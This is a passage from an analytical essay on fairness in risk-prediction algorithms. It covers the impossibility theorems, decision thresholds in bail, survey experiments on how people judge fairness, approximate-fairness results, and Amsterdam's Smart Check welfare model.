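The philosophers Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King state the moral idea more directly. They think fairness depends on whether a decision-maker is equally concerned about people from different groups, not on whether the outcomes are equal. An unequal concern shows in the decision threshold. Let *a* be how bad a judge considers a mistaken detention and *b* how bad she considers a mistaken release. Detaining someone with risk *r* has an expected cost of (1 − *r*)*a*, and releasing them has an expected cost of *rb*. She should therefore detain people whose risk is above

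*a*/(*a* + *b*)

If a judge thinks mistaken detention and mistaken release are equally bad, her threshold for detaining a defendant is a 50 percent risk. If she detains white defendants above 50 percent and Black defendants above 25 percent, she is treating the mistaken detention of a Black defendant as only a third as bad as a mistaken release.

A judge can pass this test whatever the base rates are, because she only has to use the same threshold for everyone. The test is also better than Hellman's ratio at identifying unequal concern. In the coin case, the ratio is 3 in room A and 1 in room B, even though the threshold is the same. But the ratio can still be a useful clue, because auditors often know a court's error rates and not its threshold.

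Equal thresholds don't prove equal concern. A judge might apply one threshold to everyone because she has never asked whether jail does more damage in one community than in another. If it does, *a* is larger there, and a judge who cared equally about everyone would use a higher threshold for that community. Long allowed different thresholds for this reason, and it makes the test depend on facts about harm that people may dispute.

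### Unlabelled coins

If the criteria are only evidence, the impossibility theorems do not describe a conflict between requirements of fairness. But other requirements might still conflict, and Hedden gives an example in a footnote. Suppose the coins have no labels, but we know that every coin in room A has a 0.1 chance of landing heads and every coin in room B has a 0.3 chance. A calibrated algorithm has to score everyone in room A at 0.1 and everyone in room B at 0.3, so it has to use room membership. An algorithm blind to room membership has to give everyone the same score. If the rooms are the same size, 0.2 is right on average but too high for room A and too low for room B.

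The original coin algorithm was both calibrated and blind to the rooms, so the coin case gives no reason to reject either requirement. The blind score also satisfies balance, because heads people and tails people have an average score of 0.2 in both rooms. So in this case, someone who wants to ignore group membership agrees with someone who wants balance.

Hedden first suggests looking for more information. If someone could test each coin, an algorithm could again satisfy both requirements. Where that is impossible, he thinks we might face a real dilemma, or one of the requirements might not be necessary for fairness. In the second case, he would be inclined to give up blindness.

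That seems right for rooms but is much harder to accept for race. Stewart points out that a tool can be calibrated by giving every member of a group the group's base rate, and that an innocent person from a group with a high base rate might have grounds for complaint. With the base rates in ProPublica's data, such a tool would give every Black defendant a score of 0.51 and every white defendant a score of 0.39. It would be calibrated by race, but with a cutoff of 0.5 it would send every Black defendant and no white defendant to jail, solely because of their race.

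Banning all use of group membership has drawbacks too. Hedden notes that Corbett-Davies and Goel, as well as Hellman, think using it might sometimes make an algorithm fairer. Suppose women reoffend less often than men with the same record. A tool that ignores sex will overestimate women's risk and underestimate men's, and some women will go to jail as a result. A person who objects both to that and to judging people by their sex has a value conflict, though better information about each defendant would let her satisfy both demands. Someone who objects to using sex only when better information is available has no conflict.

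### A choice between two thresholds

Choosing a threshold for bail can also be hard even if we assume nothing about statistical criteria. Suppose a court has accurate estimates of the risk that each of 200 defendants will reoffend, and half of the defendants belong to an ethnic minority.

| Risk of reoffending | Minority defendants | Majority defendants |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30 | 70 |
| 40% | 40 | 10 |
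| 60% | 30 | 20 |
| Expected number who would not reoffend | 60 | 70 |

If the court detains everyone with a risk above 50 percent, it will detain 30 minority defendants, 12 of whom would not have reoffended, and 20 majority defendants, 8 of whom would not have reoffended. The false positive rate is 20 percent for minority defendants (12 of 60) and 11 percent for majority defendants (8 of 70).

The court can make the rates equal by lowering the threshold for majority defendants to 30 percent. It will also detain the 10 majority defendants with a risk of 40 percent, 6 of whom would not have reoffended, and the false positive rate will be 20 percent for both groups. But it will release 40 minority defendants with the same risk. The 10 can reasonably complain that the court detained them because of their ethnicity, and no minority defendant is better off.

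Alternatively, the court could release 13 of the 30 minority defendants with a 60 percent risk, chosen by lot. That would lower the minority rate to about 11 percent and spare about 5 harmless people from jail. About 8 of the 13 would reoffend, and majority defendants with the same risk would stay in jail.

If unequal error rates are not unfair in themselves, the single threshold is fair. But someone can accept this and still be troubled that jail does more damage to the minority. She may think the minority has already suffered from poverty and heavy policing, and that a court should avoid adding to the burden if it can. She also thinks people with equal risks should receive equal treatment. Both aims are reasonable, but the court cannot fully satisfy both by moving its thresholds.

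How much she should give up depends on what is at stake. Hedden reports that the legal scholar Aziz Huq has suggested different risk thresholds for Black and white people when the state decides whether to use coercive measures, but only for less serious, non-violent crimes. That restriction makes sense if the main harm from a higher threshold is more crime. Releasing 13 people at high risk of shoplifting is easier to justify than releasing 13 at high risk of assault.

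### Using more than one remedy

Hedden proposes pairing a rush-hour driving charge with a tax cut for low earners, which suggests a way to avoid some of these choices. If the charge is $10 a day and a low earner drives to work 240 days a year, a tax cut of $2,400 would leave her no worse off, and she would still save $10 whenever she avoided rush hour. An exemption would also protect her income but give her no reason to drive less. Using both policies lets the city reduce rush-hour traffic and protect low earners, whereas a single policy would have to sacrifice some of one aim for the other.

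A court could similarly keep one threshold, so that it treats equal risks equally. The government could deal with the unequal burden by spending on jobs, schools or drug treatment in the neighbourhoods that lose the most people to jail.

Separate remedies work only if someone has the power to carry them out, and Hedden accepts that they may be infeasible. Reparations may have no chance of becoming law. A company that sells a risk tool can recommend how to use it but cannot make courts follow the recommendations, and a local government cannot rewrite national tax law. Some side effects may also be unavoidable, as when a fair algorithm makes statistics about a group more prominent and so strengthens a stereotype. If the tax cut is impossible, a complicated congestion charge with exemptions may be the second-best policy. Hedden maintains that fairness itself does not require the second-best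 policy, though there may be other good reasons to adopt it.

So the designer of a fair algorithm can still face a value conflict, because she may have to choose between keeping it fair and reducing the harm it does to a disadvantaged group. She might not have to choose if she had more power over taxes or policing. Hedden leaves open whether harm of this kind is itself unfair or is bad in some other way. If it is unfair, the conflict is between fairness in predictions and fairness in society. But neither has to be a statistical criterion, and the impossibility theorems do not show that they conflict.

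### Widening the question

In earlier work, Hu and Ben Green made a broader complaint that researchers were mistaking the map for the territory. If two maps disagree about where a river runs, at least one of them is wrong, and a conflict between formulas for fairness may likewise show only that the formulas are poor guides to it. The analogy is fair for the theorems. But the bail example uses no formula for fairness, so even with better formulas the court would still have to decide what to do with the 10 majority defendants.

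Green later argued that the impossibility arises because researchers analyse a single decision in isolation, so he wants them to start from the inequalities around it. In the bail example, the narrow question is where to set the threshold. Wider questions are why 70 of the minority defendants have a risk of 40 percent or more, compared with 30 of the majority defendants, and why a prediction should send anyone to jail. If the county offered people with a 60 percent risk supervision and treatment instead of jail, the 20 people it wrongly flagged would lose much less, although the false positive rates would still be 20 and 11 percent.

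Hedden's two-part remedy is much like Green's proposal, although Hedden considers the algorithm fair in the meantime and Green is less interested in certifying it as fair. Neither can help a judge who has a hearing this afternoon and no alternative to jail. She has to pick a threshold, and someone will have a reasonable complaint about it. How serious that complaint is depends largely on what happens to the people above the threshold, and a county can change that without changing the algorithm.

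## What people judge to be fair in experiments

Philosophers test claims about fairness mainly against their own judgements. But the claim that our values conflict is partly a claim about what people want, and experiments can test that. The view at stake, which Long calls pluralism, is that calibration and equal error rates both matter for fairness. He writes that if both are necessary, we face a moral dilemma wherever base rates differ.

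The theorems reveal such a dilemma in someone's values only if that person holds both requirements without exceptions. Disagreement between people is not enough. Someone who wants equal error rates unless there is a good reason for a gap has no conflict when there is a good reason.

### Two early experiments

Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, tried to find the fairness criterion that best fits each person's judgements. They recruited 200 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and assigned 100 to a scenario about predicting crime and 100 to one about predicting skin cancer. Each question showed ten imaginary people, colour-coded by race and sex, along with what two algorithms had predicted about them and what actually happened. The algorithms were equally accurate, and participants chose which they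 thought was more discriminatory.

Each participant answered up to 20 questions, which a program selected from 9,262 to best distinguish between statistical parity, equal accuracy, predictive parity and equal false negative rates. In the crime scenario, the program matched 80 percent of participants to statistical parity with high confidence, 4 percent to equal false negative rates and 2 percent to predictive parity. In the cancer scenario, it matched 73 percent to statistical parity and nobody to equal false negative rates or predictive parity.

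The researchers had expected most people in the crime scenario to favour equal error rates. Statistical parity may have done well because it is the easiest criterion to check on such a screen, where a participant can count the predictions for each group and ignore what happened later. When the researchers showed 20 more people in each scenario the figures for all four criteria, the program still matched 17 of the 20 to statistical parity in the crime scenario, but only 9 of the 20 in the cancer scenario.

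This method cannot detect a conflict within one person, because it assumes that everyone follows a single criterion. Someone who cared about two would be matched to one of them or to none. One unmatched participant sometimes cited false negative rates and sometimes accuracy, so she may have cared about both or had no settled view. *Fairness Perceptions in Regression-based Predictive Models* (2025) describes a more flexible method, which estimates how much weight a group of 75 people gives to each of three criteria for an organ transplant tool. But these weights do not show whether anyone considers a criterion necessary.

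Harrison, Hanson and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning*, asked people about trade-offs more directly. Each of 502 Mechanical Turk workers compared two models for deciding who gets bail. In one comparison, the first model was 61 percent accurate for both Black and white defendants, but mistakenly denied bail to 45 percent of one group and 24 percent of the other. The second mistakenly denied bail to 35 percent of each group, but was 79 percent accurate for one and 53 percent for the other.

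When the gaps put Black defendants at a disadvantage, 57 percent of participants preferred the model with equal false positive rates and 18 percent preferred the one with equal accuracy. When the gaps put white defendants at a disadvantage, the figures were 54 and 15 percent. The rest were unsure. Most of the other comparisons, which also involved equal rates of bail and whether the model used race, produced no significant preference. In each of these, at least 24 percent of participants chose each option.

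Harrison and colleagues present equal accuracy and equal false positive rates as mutually exclusive, but a tool can have both. A tool that misclassifies 30 percent of reoffenders and 30 percent of everyone else in every group is 70 percent accurate in each, whatever the base rates. The experiment therefore shows whether people mind a gap in accuracy more than a gap in false positive rates, but not how they respond when two things they want are incompatible.

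Participants cared about more than equality. About 39 percent rated at least one model as at most somewhat biased and at most somewhat fair. One explained that mistakenly denying bail to 35 percent of each race was unbiased but still seemed like a lot of errors. Of those who compared equal accuracy with equal false positive rates, 66 to 81 percent would have preferred a human judge to either model, although the theorems also apply to a judge's predictions.

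### When a gap has an explanation

People might want equal figures only when nothing justifies a difference. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, tested this with 28 questions about a hospital that uses AI to predict cancer in two groups, Race A and Race B. Most of the questions began with the accuracy of a model trained only on Race A and of another trained only on Race B. In one example, these were 88 and 78 percent. Participants then rated three possible versions of the hospital's final system from 1 (most unfair) to 7 (most fair):

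- 88 percent accuracy for both races
- 83 percent accuracy for both races
- 88 percent accuracy for Race A and 78 percent for Race B

When the two separate models were equally accurate, participants gave higher ratings to systems that were equally accurate for both races. When the question gave no accuracy figures, they favoured equal accuracy at the higher level. But when the separate models differed by 10 percentage points, the system that kept that difference had the highest average rating.

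Its lead over equality at the average level was statistically significant. Its lead over equality at the higher level was less certain. For three of the four pairs of accuracy figures, the paper reports only that the p-value was below 0.1, whereas the usual cutoff is 0.05. (A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if people had no real preference.)

That second comparison is puzzling because raising Race B from 78 to 88 percent would help its members without harming Race A, and it is hard to think of a principle of fairness that this would violate. Participants may have doubted that such a system was possible. Tong and colleagues suggest that people treated the separate models' accuracy as a baseline and judged the final system by how far it departed from that baseline.

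The questions also varied the amount of training data for each race, which gave participants a clue about the cause of the gap. If a model is less accurate for the race with less data, more data might close the gap, but if it is less accurate for the race with more data, that race's cancers may be harder to predict. In the second case, participants rated the system that kept the gap significantly higher than the alternatives in three of four comparisons. When the race with more accurate predictions had more data, none of the differences were significant. The paper's abstract gives the opposite impression, that people were especially willing to keep a gap that an imbalance in the data could explain.

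This is only modest evidence that people respond to causes, because keeping the gap had the highest average rating in both situations, and a significant result in one situation but not in another does not prove that the two differ. If people do respond to causes, they do not treat equality as a strict requirement. Their judgments are then closer to Fleisher's view that a gap is a reason to suspect unfairness, but a good explanation can remove the suspicion.

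The sample was small and unusual. Of the 380 people who began the survey, 186 did not finish. The researchers also excluded people who answered too quickly, gave almost the same rating throughout or changed their answers by more than 1.5 points on average when asked a question again, which left 85 people. Excluding people who changed their answers makes sense as a check on attention, but it means we can't use the study to estimate how common inconsistency is.

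The researchers recruited through computer science mailing lists, graduate dormitories and LinkedIn groups about data science, so most participants had technical training. They answered between November 2023 and January 2024, and the paper appeared in March 2026. Everyone rated every system, but the statistical tests assume the ratings came from different people. The questions varied accuracy instead of base rates, which Tong and colleagues thought would confuse people, so no participant faced the situation the theorems describe.

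### When a principle has a cost

In July 2020 Nyarko, Goel and Sommers surveyed 1,009 Americans for *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning*. They asked half whether a tool that estimates defendants' risk before trial should consider race, and the other half whether it should consider sex. Among participants who received no further information, 90 percent preferred a tool that ignored race, often for explicitly moral reasons, and 65 percent preferred one that ignored sex.

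Other participants first read a short argument from experts. In the version about race, the experts argued that police often arrest Black men for minor violations but let white men go. They concluded that three prior arrests are a weaker sign of danger in a Black man than in a white man, so a tool that ignores race will overestimate the risk from Black defendants. Among people who read this, the researchers could no longer detect an average preference for ignoring race. The argument had similar effects on 209 computer scientists and 249 lawyers.

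In the passage, ignoring race conflicts with calibrating scores by race, because if the scores ignored race, the same score would indicate less risk for a Black defendant than for a white one. Hedden's example of coins without labels has the same conflict, and there he was inclined to give up blindness to group membership. Many of these participants seem to agree with him even when the groups are races.

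Survey respondents also chose between two reasons for ignoring race or sex. One was that it is wrong to judge people by what others in their group have done. The other was that using race or sex could lead courts to detain more Black people or women. Even among those who had read no argument, a quarter chose the second reason. For them, ignoring group membership was a way to protect a disadvantaged group, so they would face no conflict if it harmed that group instead.

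The experiment has two weaknesses as evidence about conflicting values. Each participant saw only one version, so the results show a difference between groups and not whether anyone changed her mind. The passage also gave only one side of the argument and stated that the blind tool "discriminates on the basis of race," so some participants may have deferred to the experts without giving up a principle of their own.

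### Disagreement about who has been wronged

*Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, one about hiring and one about bail, with 1,193 Americans in total. Some participants read about an algorithm the researchers call fair, which treated similar people alike whatever their group. Others read about an affirmative algorithm, which favoured historically marginalized groups, or a discriminatory one, which favoured historically privileged groups. The descriptions did not use these labels or name the groups. A control group read nothing about how the algorithm treated groups.

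People of every political leaning, race and gender rated the fair algorithm well. In the hiring experiment, participants on average rated the affirmative algorithm between the fair and discriminatory ones, and more liberal participants trusted and supported it more. In the bail experiment, participants on average rated the affirmative algorithm as badly as the discriminatory one, but non-white participants rated it higher than white participants did.

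The researchers also asked which groups participants considered historically marginalized. Liberals were more likely to name racial minorities, women and LGBTQ+ people, and in the bail experiment white participants were less likely to name racial minorities. Lima and colleagues conclude that people disagree about affirmative algorithms partly because they disagree about who has been marginalized. If so, a liberal and a conservative could both believe in helping people whom society has wronged and still disagree about a particular algorithm. But the survey does not establish that beliefs about who has been marginalized cause attitudes toward the algorithms, since people's politics could shape both.

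These findings don't show which statistical criterion people would choose. The participants learned nothing about error rates or how reliable the predictions were, and an algorithm that treats similar people alike can have equal or unequal error rates across groups.

### Why the answers shift

Across these experiments, people have favoured statistical parity, equal false positive rates, equal accuracy and unequal accuracy. These results give little support to the idea that people's values are inconsistent. Most of the shifts are between different people who answered different questions. Participants in Tong's study answered a series of questions, but the facts changed from one question to the next. Someone who accepts a gap in one case and rejects it in another may be applying a single principle to both.

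The way researchers present the choice affects what people judge to be fair. Srivastava and colleagues found strong support for statistical parity. Harrison and colleagues recruited from the same website and asked about a similar subject, but found that when white defendants were at a disadvantage, 47 percent of participants preferred equal false positive rates and only 16 percent preferred equal rates of bail. They think the difference may come from how the studies displayed the information, since one showed ten individuals in colour and the other showed bar charts with percentages. *Explaining Models* (2019) likewise found that people's judgements of fairness depended on how the researchers explained the model and on people's existing views of machine learning.

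Sensitivity to causes explains some of the remaining shifts, but the evidence is mixed. In Lima's experiments, some participants read two paragraphs about how companies or courts had discriminated against some groups and favoured others. This did not significantly affect their ratings of any algorithm, whereas the passage about arrests in the study by Nyarko and colleagues had a large effect. The arrests passage probably had more effect because it explained how a particular rule would produce a particular error, while people cannot infer from general injustice in hiring what an algorithm should do about it.

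Judgements may also vary less between settings than philosophers expect. *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (2026) asked people about trade-offs in decisions about insurance, jobs, mortgages and prison. Their preferences differed significantly between these settings for only two of the trade-offs, both between fairness and protecting information about the training data. One might have expected larger differences if fairness requires different criteria for punishment and lending, as some of Hedden's critics suggest.

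### The missing experiment

People seem to endorse each side of the theorems in some setting, but the evidence comes from different people thinking about different decisions. Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021), in *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, interviewed people and let them explore an algorithm's predictions on a screen. According to Lima and colleagues, these participants preferred algorithms with equal true positive and false positive rates, which amounts to equalized odds. In Saxena and co-authors' study of loans, people preferred to make each applicant's chance of approval proportional to the chance that the applicant was the best choice. Srivastava and colleagues consider that close to calibration.

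No published experiment appears to have identified people who endorse both calibration and equal error rates, shown them that the two clash, and recorded what they gave up. In *Public Attitudes on Performance for Algorithmic and Human Decision-Makers*, Bansak and Paulson asked 9,000 people to choose between decision-makers with different false positive rates for white and minority defendants or loan applicants, but they did not vary calibration.

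A better test would start with a case where both requirements can be met. Participants would read about two counties with the same reoffending rate and say whether a risk score must mean the same thing in both, and whether people who behave alike must have the same average score in both. They would also say whether they could imagine any exceptions. The theorems would call into question only the views of people who endorsed both requirements without exceptions.

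She would then see North and South, which have different reoffending rates, and try to satisfy both requirements by changing the scores herself. The scores might satisfy balance at first but be calibrated only in North, with South's scores too high. If she lowered South's scores to match its reoffending rates, its reoffenders and non-reoffenders would both have lower average scores than North's.

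Once the participant had seen this, the researchers would ask her which scores the court should use and, more importantly, whether anyone would still have a complaint about them. If she chose calibrated scores and said that nobody would have a complaint, she would be agreeing with Hedden that equal averages were never a requirement of fairness. If she chose them but said that harmless defendants in North would still have a complaint, she would be giving up something she still valued. Her values would conflict in this case, but that would not show that they were inconsistent.

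Researchers would need to give different participants different explanations of why the counties' reoffending rates differ. Some would read that the police in North make more arrests for the same conduct, others that people there really commit more crime, and others that a lottery assigned the defendants to the counties. If people dropped equal averages only after reading about the lottery, the coin case would not describe how they think about race. The researchers would also have to present the same facts in several formats and repeat the questions some weeks later. A control group would answer twice about counties with equal reoffending rates, to show how much answers change when there is nothing to reconcile.

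### What survey answers cannot show

Even a perfect version of this experiment would not show what fairness requires. If most people in a town approved of segregated schools, a survey could measure their views accurately, but the schools would still be unfair. Srivastava and colleagues call their work descriptive, but also argue that the most appropriate criterion is the one that reflects people's idea of fairness. *Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020) objects that this treats people as good judges of what is actually fair.

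The study's main result illustrates the problem. If fairness requires statistical parity, a perfect predictor is unfair wherever base rates differ. The participants whom the program matched to statistical parity never had to say whether they accepted this consequence. After the task, one participant wondered whether predicting correctly could be discriminatory, and called it "something to mull over." If participants would withdraw their answers after five minutes' thought, those answers are weak evidence even of their own values.

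People's judgements of fairness can also depend on things unrelated to fairness. Tong and colleagues cite earlier research in which people rated an algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favour. In one experiment in *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models* (2024), people judged by a model did not reliably rate it as less fair when it treated groups unequally, even if it was biased against their own group.

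But philosophers cannot dismiss such evidence entirely, because they also rely on judgements about cases, as Hedden does with the coins. If most people who understood his example thought the algorithm was unfair to room B, he would have to explain why they were wrong. If many people felt bound by both calibration and equal error rates, this would show that they experience a conflict. Whether they are right to feel bound by both would still depend on the arguments about coins, grades and bail.

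## What data from real systems show

The impossibility theorems rule out exact equality, but few institutions would insist on it. A court would probably accept a tool with false positive rates of 20 percent for one group and 21 percent for another. If real tools can come that close on several criteria at once, people who value all those criteria give up little in practice.

### Close to equal on three measures

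Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, let each measure differ between groups by up to a chosen tolerance. They start with false positive rates, false negative rates and overall accuracy. Picture every possible pair of error rates for one group as a point in a square whose sides run from 0 to 1. If the base rates differ by *d* and the tolerance is *t*, the share of the square for which the other group can match all three measures is

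4*t*/*d* − 4*t*²/*d*²

as long as *t* is no more than half of *d*. With base rates 20 points apart, a tolerance of 1 point leaves 19 percent of the square, and a tolerance of 5 points leaves 75 percent. But equal accuracy was never the main difficulty, since it is compatible with equal error rates.

The harder case replaces accuracy with positive predictive value, so Chouldechova's theorem applies again. Bell and colleagues found no simple formula for this case, so they had a computer count the combinations that work when every rate is a whole percentage. The total rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of 10 points. With a tolerance of 5 points, many combinations still worked for groups with base rates up to 20 points apart.

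The hypothetical counties of North and South, where 50 and 30 percent of defendants reoffend, are exactly that far apart. A tool could produce these results:

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders flagged | 90 of 150 | 54 of 90 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 15 of 150 | 12 of 210 |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 6% |
| Positive predictive value | 86% | 82% |

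No gap is larger than 5 points. But the tool is 1.75 times as likely to flag a harmless defendant in North as in South, so someone who compares ratios would not call the false positive rates close.

This tool is also much more reliable than COMPAS, whose higher-risk ratings were correct only about 60 percent of the time. Suppose a tool had COMPAS's figures for each race, faced Broward County's base rates, and identified the same share of reoffenders in each group. By Chouldechova's equation, its false positive rates could be within 5 points of each other only if that share were no more than 29 percent. If the shares may also differ by 5 points, the limits rise to about 42 percent of Black and 47 percent of white reoffenders. COMPAS identified 72 and 52 percent. A tool as reliable as COMPAS could therefore come close to equality on all three measures only by missing more than half of reoffenders.

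Bell and colleagues also searched real data on Ukrainian school exams, Portuguese pupils' grades, Taiwanese loans and Bangladeshi diabetes patients, and from an American census survey. This time, each group's rates had to be between 0.8 and 1.2 times those of a reference group. They tried 32 combinations of a predicted outcome and a way of grouping people, such as predicting failure in mathematics with pupils grouped by sex. In 15, a suitable selection of people existed whatever share of the population it had to contain. In 14, one existed only for some shares, and in 3 there was none.

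The failures involved traits that were much more common in one group than in another. In one case, the base rates were 27 percent for rural pupils and 9 percent for urban pupils. Census data with base rates from 49 to 69 percent caused fewer problems, although the gap between groups was slightly larger in percentage points.

Small selections were the easiest to make fair by this standard. Bell and colleagues point out that a short list can be limited to the most certain cases, which raises its predictive value. But a short list also makes the false negative test very easy to pass. If a school with few tutoring places reaches 2 percent of the struggling pupils in one group and 10 percent in another, its false negative rates are 98 and 90 percent. The ratio of these rates is well within the limits, even though a struggling pupil in the second group is five times as likely to get help.

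The search also selected people using their actual outcomes, which no real institution knows when it makes its decisions. The results therefore show that approximate fairness is mathematically possible, but not that anyone could have picked those people in advance.

In *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, Hsu, Nandy and colleagues (2022) adjusted the scores of existing models, which is closer to real use. Their program sorts people into bins by score and calculates, separately for each group, the probability of moving a person between bins. They designed it to move people as little as possible while bringing the groups close on statistical parity, equalized odds and the weaker form of calibration.

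Hsu and colleagues report two comparisons on held-out data. In one, the largest gap in equalized odds for any bin fell from 3.3 to 1.4 percentage points, and the largest gap in statistical parity fell from 2.1 to 1.1, with almost no loss of accuracy. But the largest gap in calibration rose from 14.7 to 15.5 points. In the other comparison, the calibration gap fell only from 10.9 to 9.9. They conclude that trade-offs between definitions of fairness can be negligible, but concede that calibration improved least reliably. This limits their conclusion considerably, because calibration is one side of the best-known conflict.

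The adjustment can also give two people with the same original score different new scores because they belong to different groups. Someone who accepts all three criteria may consider that a minor drawback, but someone who agrees with Hedden would see it as a new unfairness, introduced to satisfy criteria that, in their view, fairness never required. Even if the adjustment succeeded completely, it would show only that the conflict was mild for people who accept all three criteria, not that they are right to accept them.

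Results from September 2026 suggest that institutions can have trouble meeting even one criterion. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested a standard program, which gives each group its own threshold, in eight settings, including criminal justice, lending, health care and education. The program narrowed the gap between groups' shares of positive predictions in 9 of the 14 cases where the gap initially exceeded 20 percentage points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 cases where it was initially below 5 points.

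Most of the failures with large initial gaps were measurement problems. The COMPAS test data, for example, included only seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, so a change in one or two predictions could determine the size of the gap. Once Narla left out groups of fewer than 30, the program succeeded in 13 of the 14 cases.

Some successes are also less attractive than they look. In data on consumer loans, one model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. The program made the two rates nearly equal, but only by predicting default for about 40 percent of borrowers at every income level, when 20 percent defaulted. Part of that increase came from a change in how the program weighed mistakes. Still, the poorest borrowers were no better off, because the program just predicted default about as often for richer borrowers as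 for them. Narla imposed statistical parity and equalized odds separately, so the results do not measure how much the two criteria conflict.

### The cost of equal rates in Broward County

Changing a tool to meet a fairness criterion may also reduce public safety. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) estimated this effect from ProPublica's data in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*. They used records of 3,377 Black and white defendants to build their own model of the risk that a defendant would be arrested for a violent crime within two years. They assumed that the county would detain 30 percent of defendants, about the share whom COMPAS rated medium or high risk.

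Corbett-Davies and colleagues compared the safest rule, which detains the riskiest 30 percent of defendants whatever their race, with the safest rule under each of three fairness constraints. The unconstrained rule would detain 40 percent of Black defendants and 18 percent of white defendants. Among defendants with no violent rearrest, it would detain 32 percent of those who are Black and 14 percent of those who are white.

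| Constraint | Detainees whom the safest rule would release | Estimated rise in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates (statistical parity) | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with a similar number of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

If the county detained 30 percent of all 3,377 defendants, equalizing false positive rates would mean detaining about 140 lower-risk people in place of the same number of higher-risk people. Released defendants would then commit about 7 percent more violent crimes than under the safest rule.

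These estimates assume that all violent crimes are equally serious and that detention is equally harmful to everyone, although a month in jail may do more harm to a single parent than to someone with no dependants. They leave out long-term effects, such as the effect on a neighbourhood of having many residents in jail. They count rearrests over two years, but pretrial detention lasts only until the trial, which may come much sooner. They also assume that the county can only jail people or release them. Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that social services or supervision outside jail might reduce crime too, and with those available, equal rates might do less harm.

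Someone who thought fairness required only equal false positive rates would still have to decide how much crime to accept in exchange for them, so the tradeoff between reducing crime and equalizing false positive rates doesn't come from a clash between two fairness criteria. It doesn't depend on unequal base rates either, because groups with the same base rate can have different distributions of risk, which can make their false positive rates unequal (a problem called infra-marginality).

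A loss of safety does not prove that a criterion is mistaken either. Courts acquit defendants when the evidence is weak, knowing that some of them are dangerous, and few people conclude that fair trials are a bad idea. The estimates measure the size of that loss. Someone who thinks that unequal false positive rates are unfair to harmless defendants can ask whether removing the inequality is worth 7 percent more violent crime, but a person who sees no unfairness in it has no reason to accept any increase.

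### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Few public bodies have documented their choice of a fairness criterion as openly as Amsterdam. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for further investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit applicants at home. They found nothing wrong in more than half of the applications they investigated. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors.

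Amsterdam also had political reasons to be careful. The Dutch government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and resigned over the scandal in 2021. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city consulted experts, tested for bias and asked welfare recipients for their views. City staff trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and gave it 15 facts about each applicant, leaving out sex, nationality, age and postcode.

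The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and had the city run further tests on its confidential data. For the original model, the results included these figures:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

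The pattern is similar to the one in Broward. A flag was somewhat more reliable for non-Dutch applicants, as Northpointe's defenders would want, but non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong were much more likely to be flagged than Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong.

The city chose to equalize the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, a measure that is not among Hedden's eleven criteria. It reasoned that needless investigations are a burden that every group should bear equally. It thought that comparing the share of flags that were wrong focused too much on the model's efficiency.

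Even wrongly flagging an equal share of each group leaves applicants who did not need investigation with unequal risks of being flagged. The figures imply that about 60 percent of the non-Dutch applications and 47 percent of the Dutch ones needed investigation. If the city had wrongly flagged 15 percent of each group, the false positive rate would have been 37 percent for non-Dutch applicants and 28 percent for Dutch applicants.

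The measure had a practical advantage, which may or may not have influenced the city. Officials can calculate it by investigating only the people the model flags. To calculate a false positive rate, they also need to know how many of the people it did not flag had made no mistake. An institution's choice of criterion can therefore reflect what its officials can count or which scandal they fear, as well as what they value.

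The original model was biased according to the city's measure. It was 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Human caseworkers, by contrast, more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

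To correct the bias against migrants, Amsterdam changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applications that had needed investigation, it gave more weight to those from Western nationals and less to those from non-Western nationals. It did the reverse among applications that had not needed it. In tests, the retrained model wrongly flagged nearly equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. The city stated in the Dutch algorithm register that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

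As a side effect, the correction widened the gap in how often flags were wrong, as well as the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants. Lighthouse Reports writes that such results are "mathematically guaranteed". When base rates differ, narrowing a gap in false positive rates must widen the gap in how often flags are wrong, the gap in the share of people flagged, or both.

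No theorem about these measures required the city to accept a wider gap. Suppose it had cancelled one in five of the original model's flags on non-Dutch applicants at random. The false positive rate for non-Dutch applicants would have fallen from 44 to 35 percent and the share flagged from 53 to 42 percent, both closer to the Dutch figures. Wrong flags would have fallen to 14 percent of all non-Dutch applicants, almost the same as for Dutch applicants. The remaining flags would have been as reliable as before. There are real objections to this change, since the city would have missed more faulty applications and treated people differently because of their nationality.

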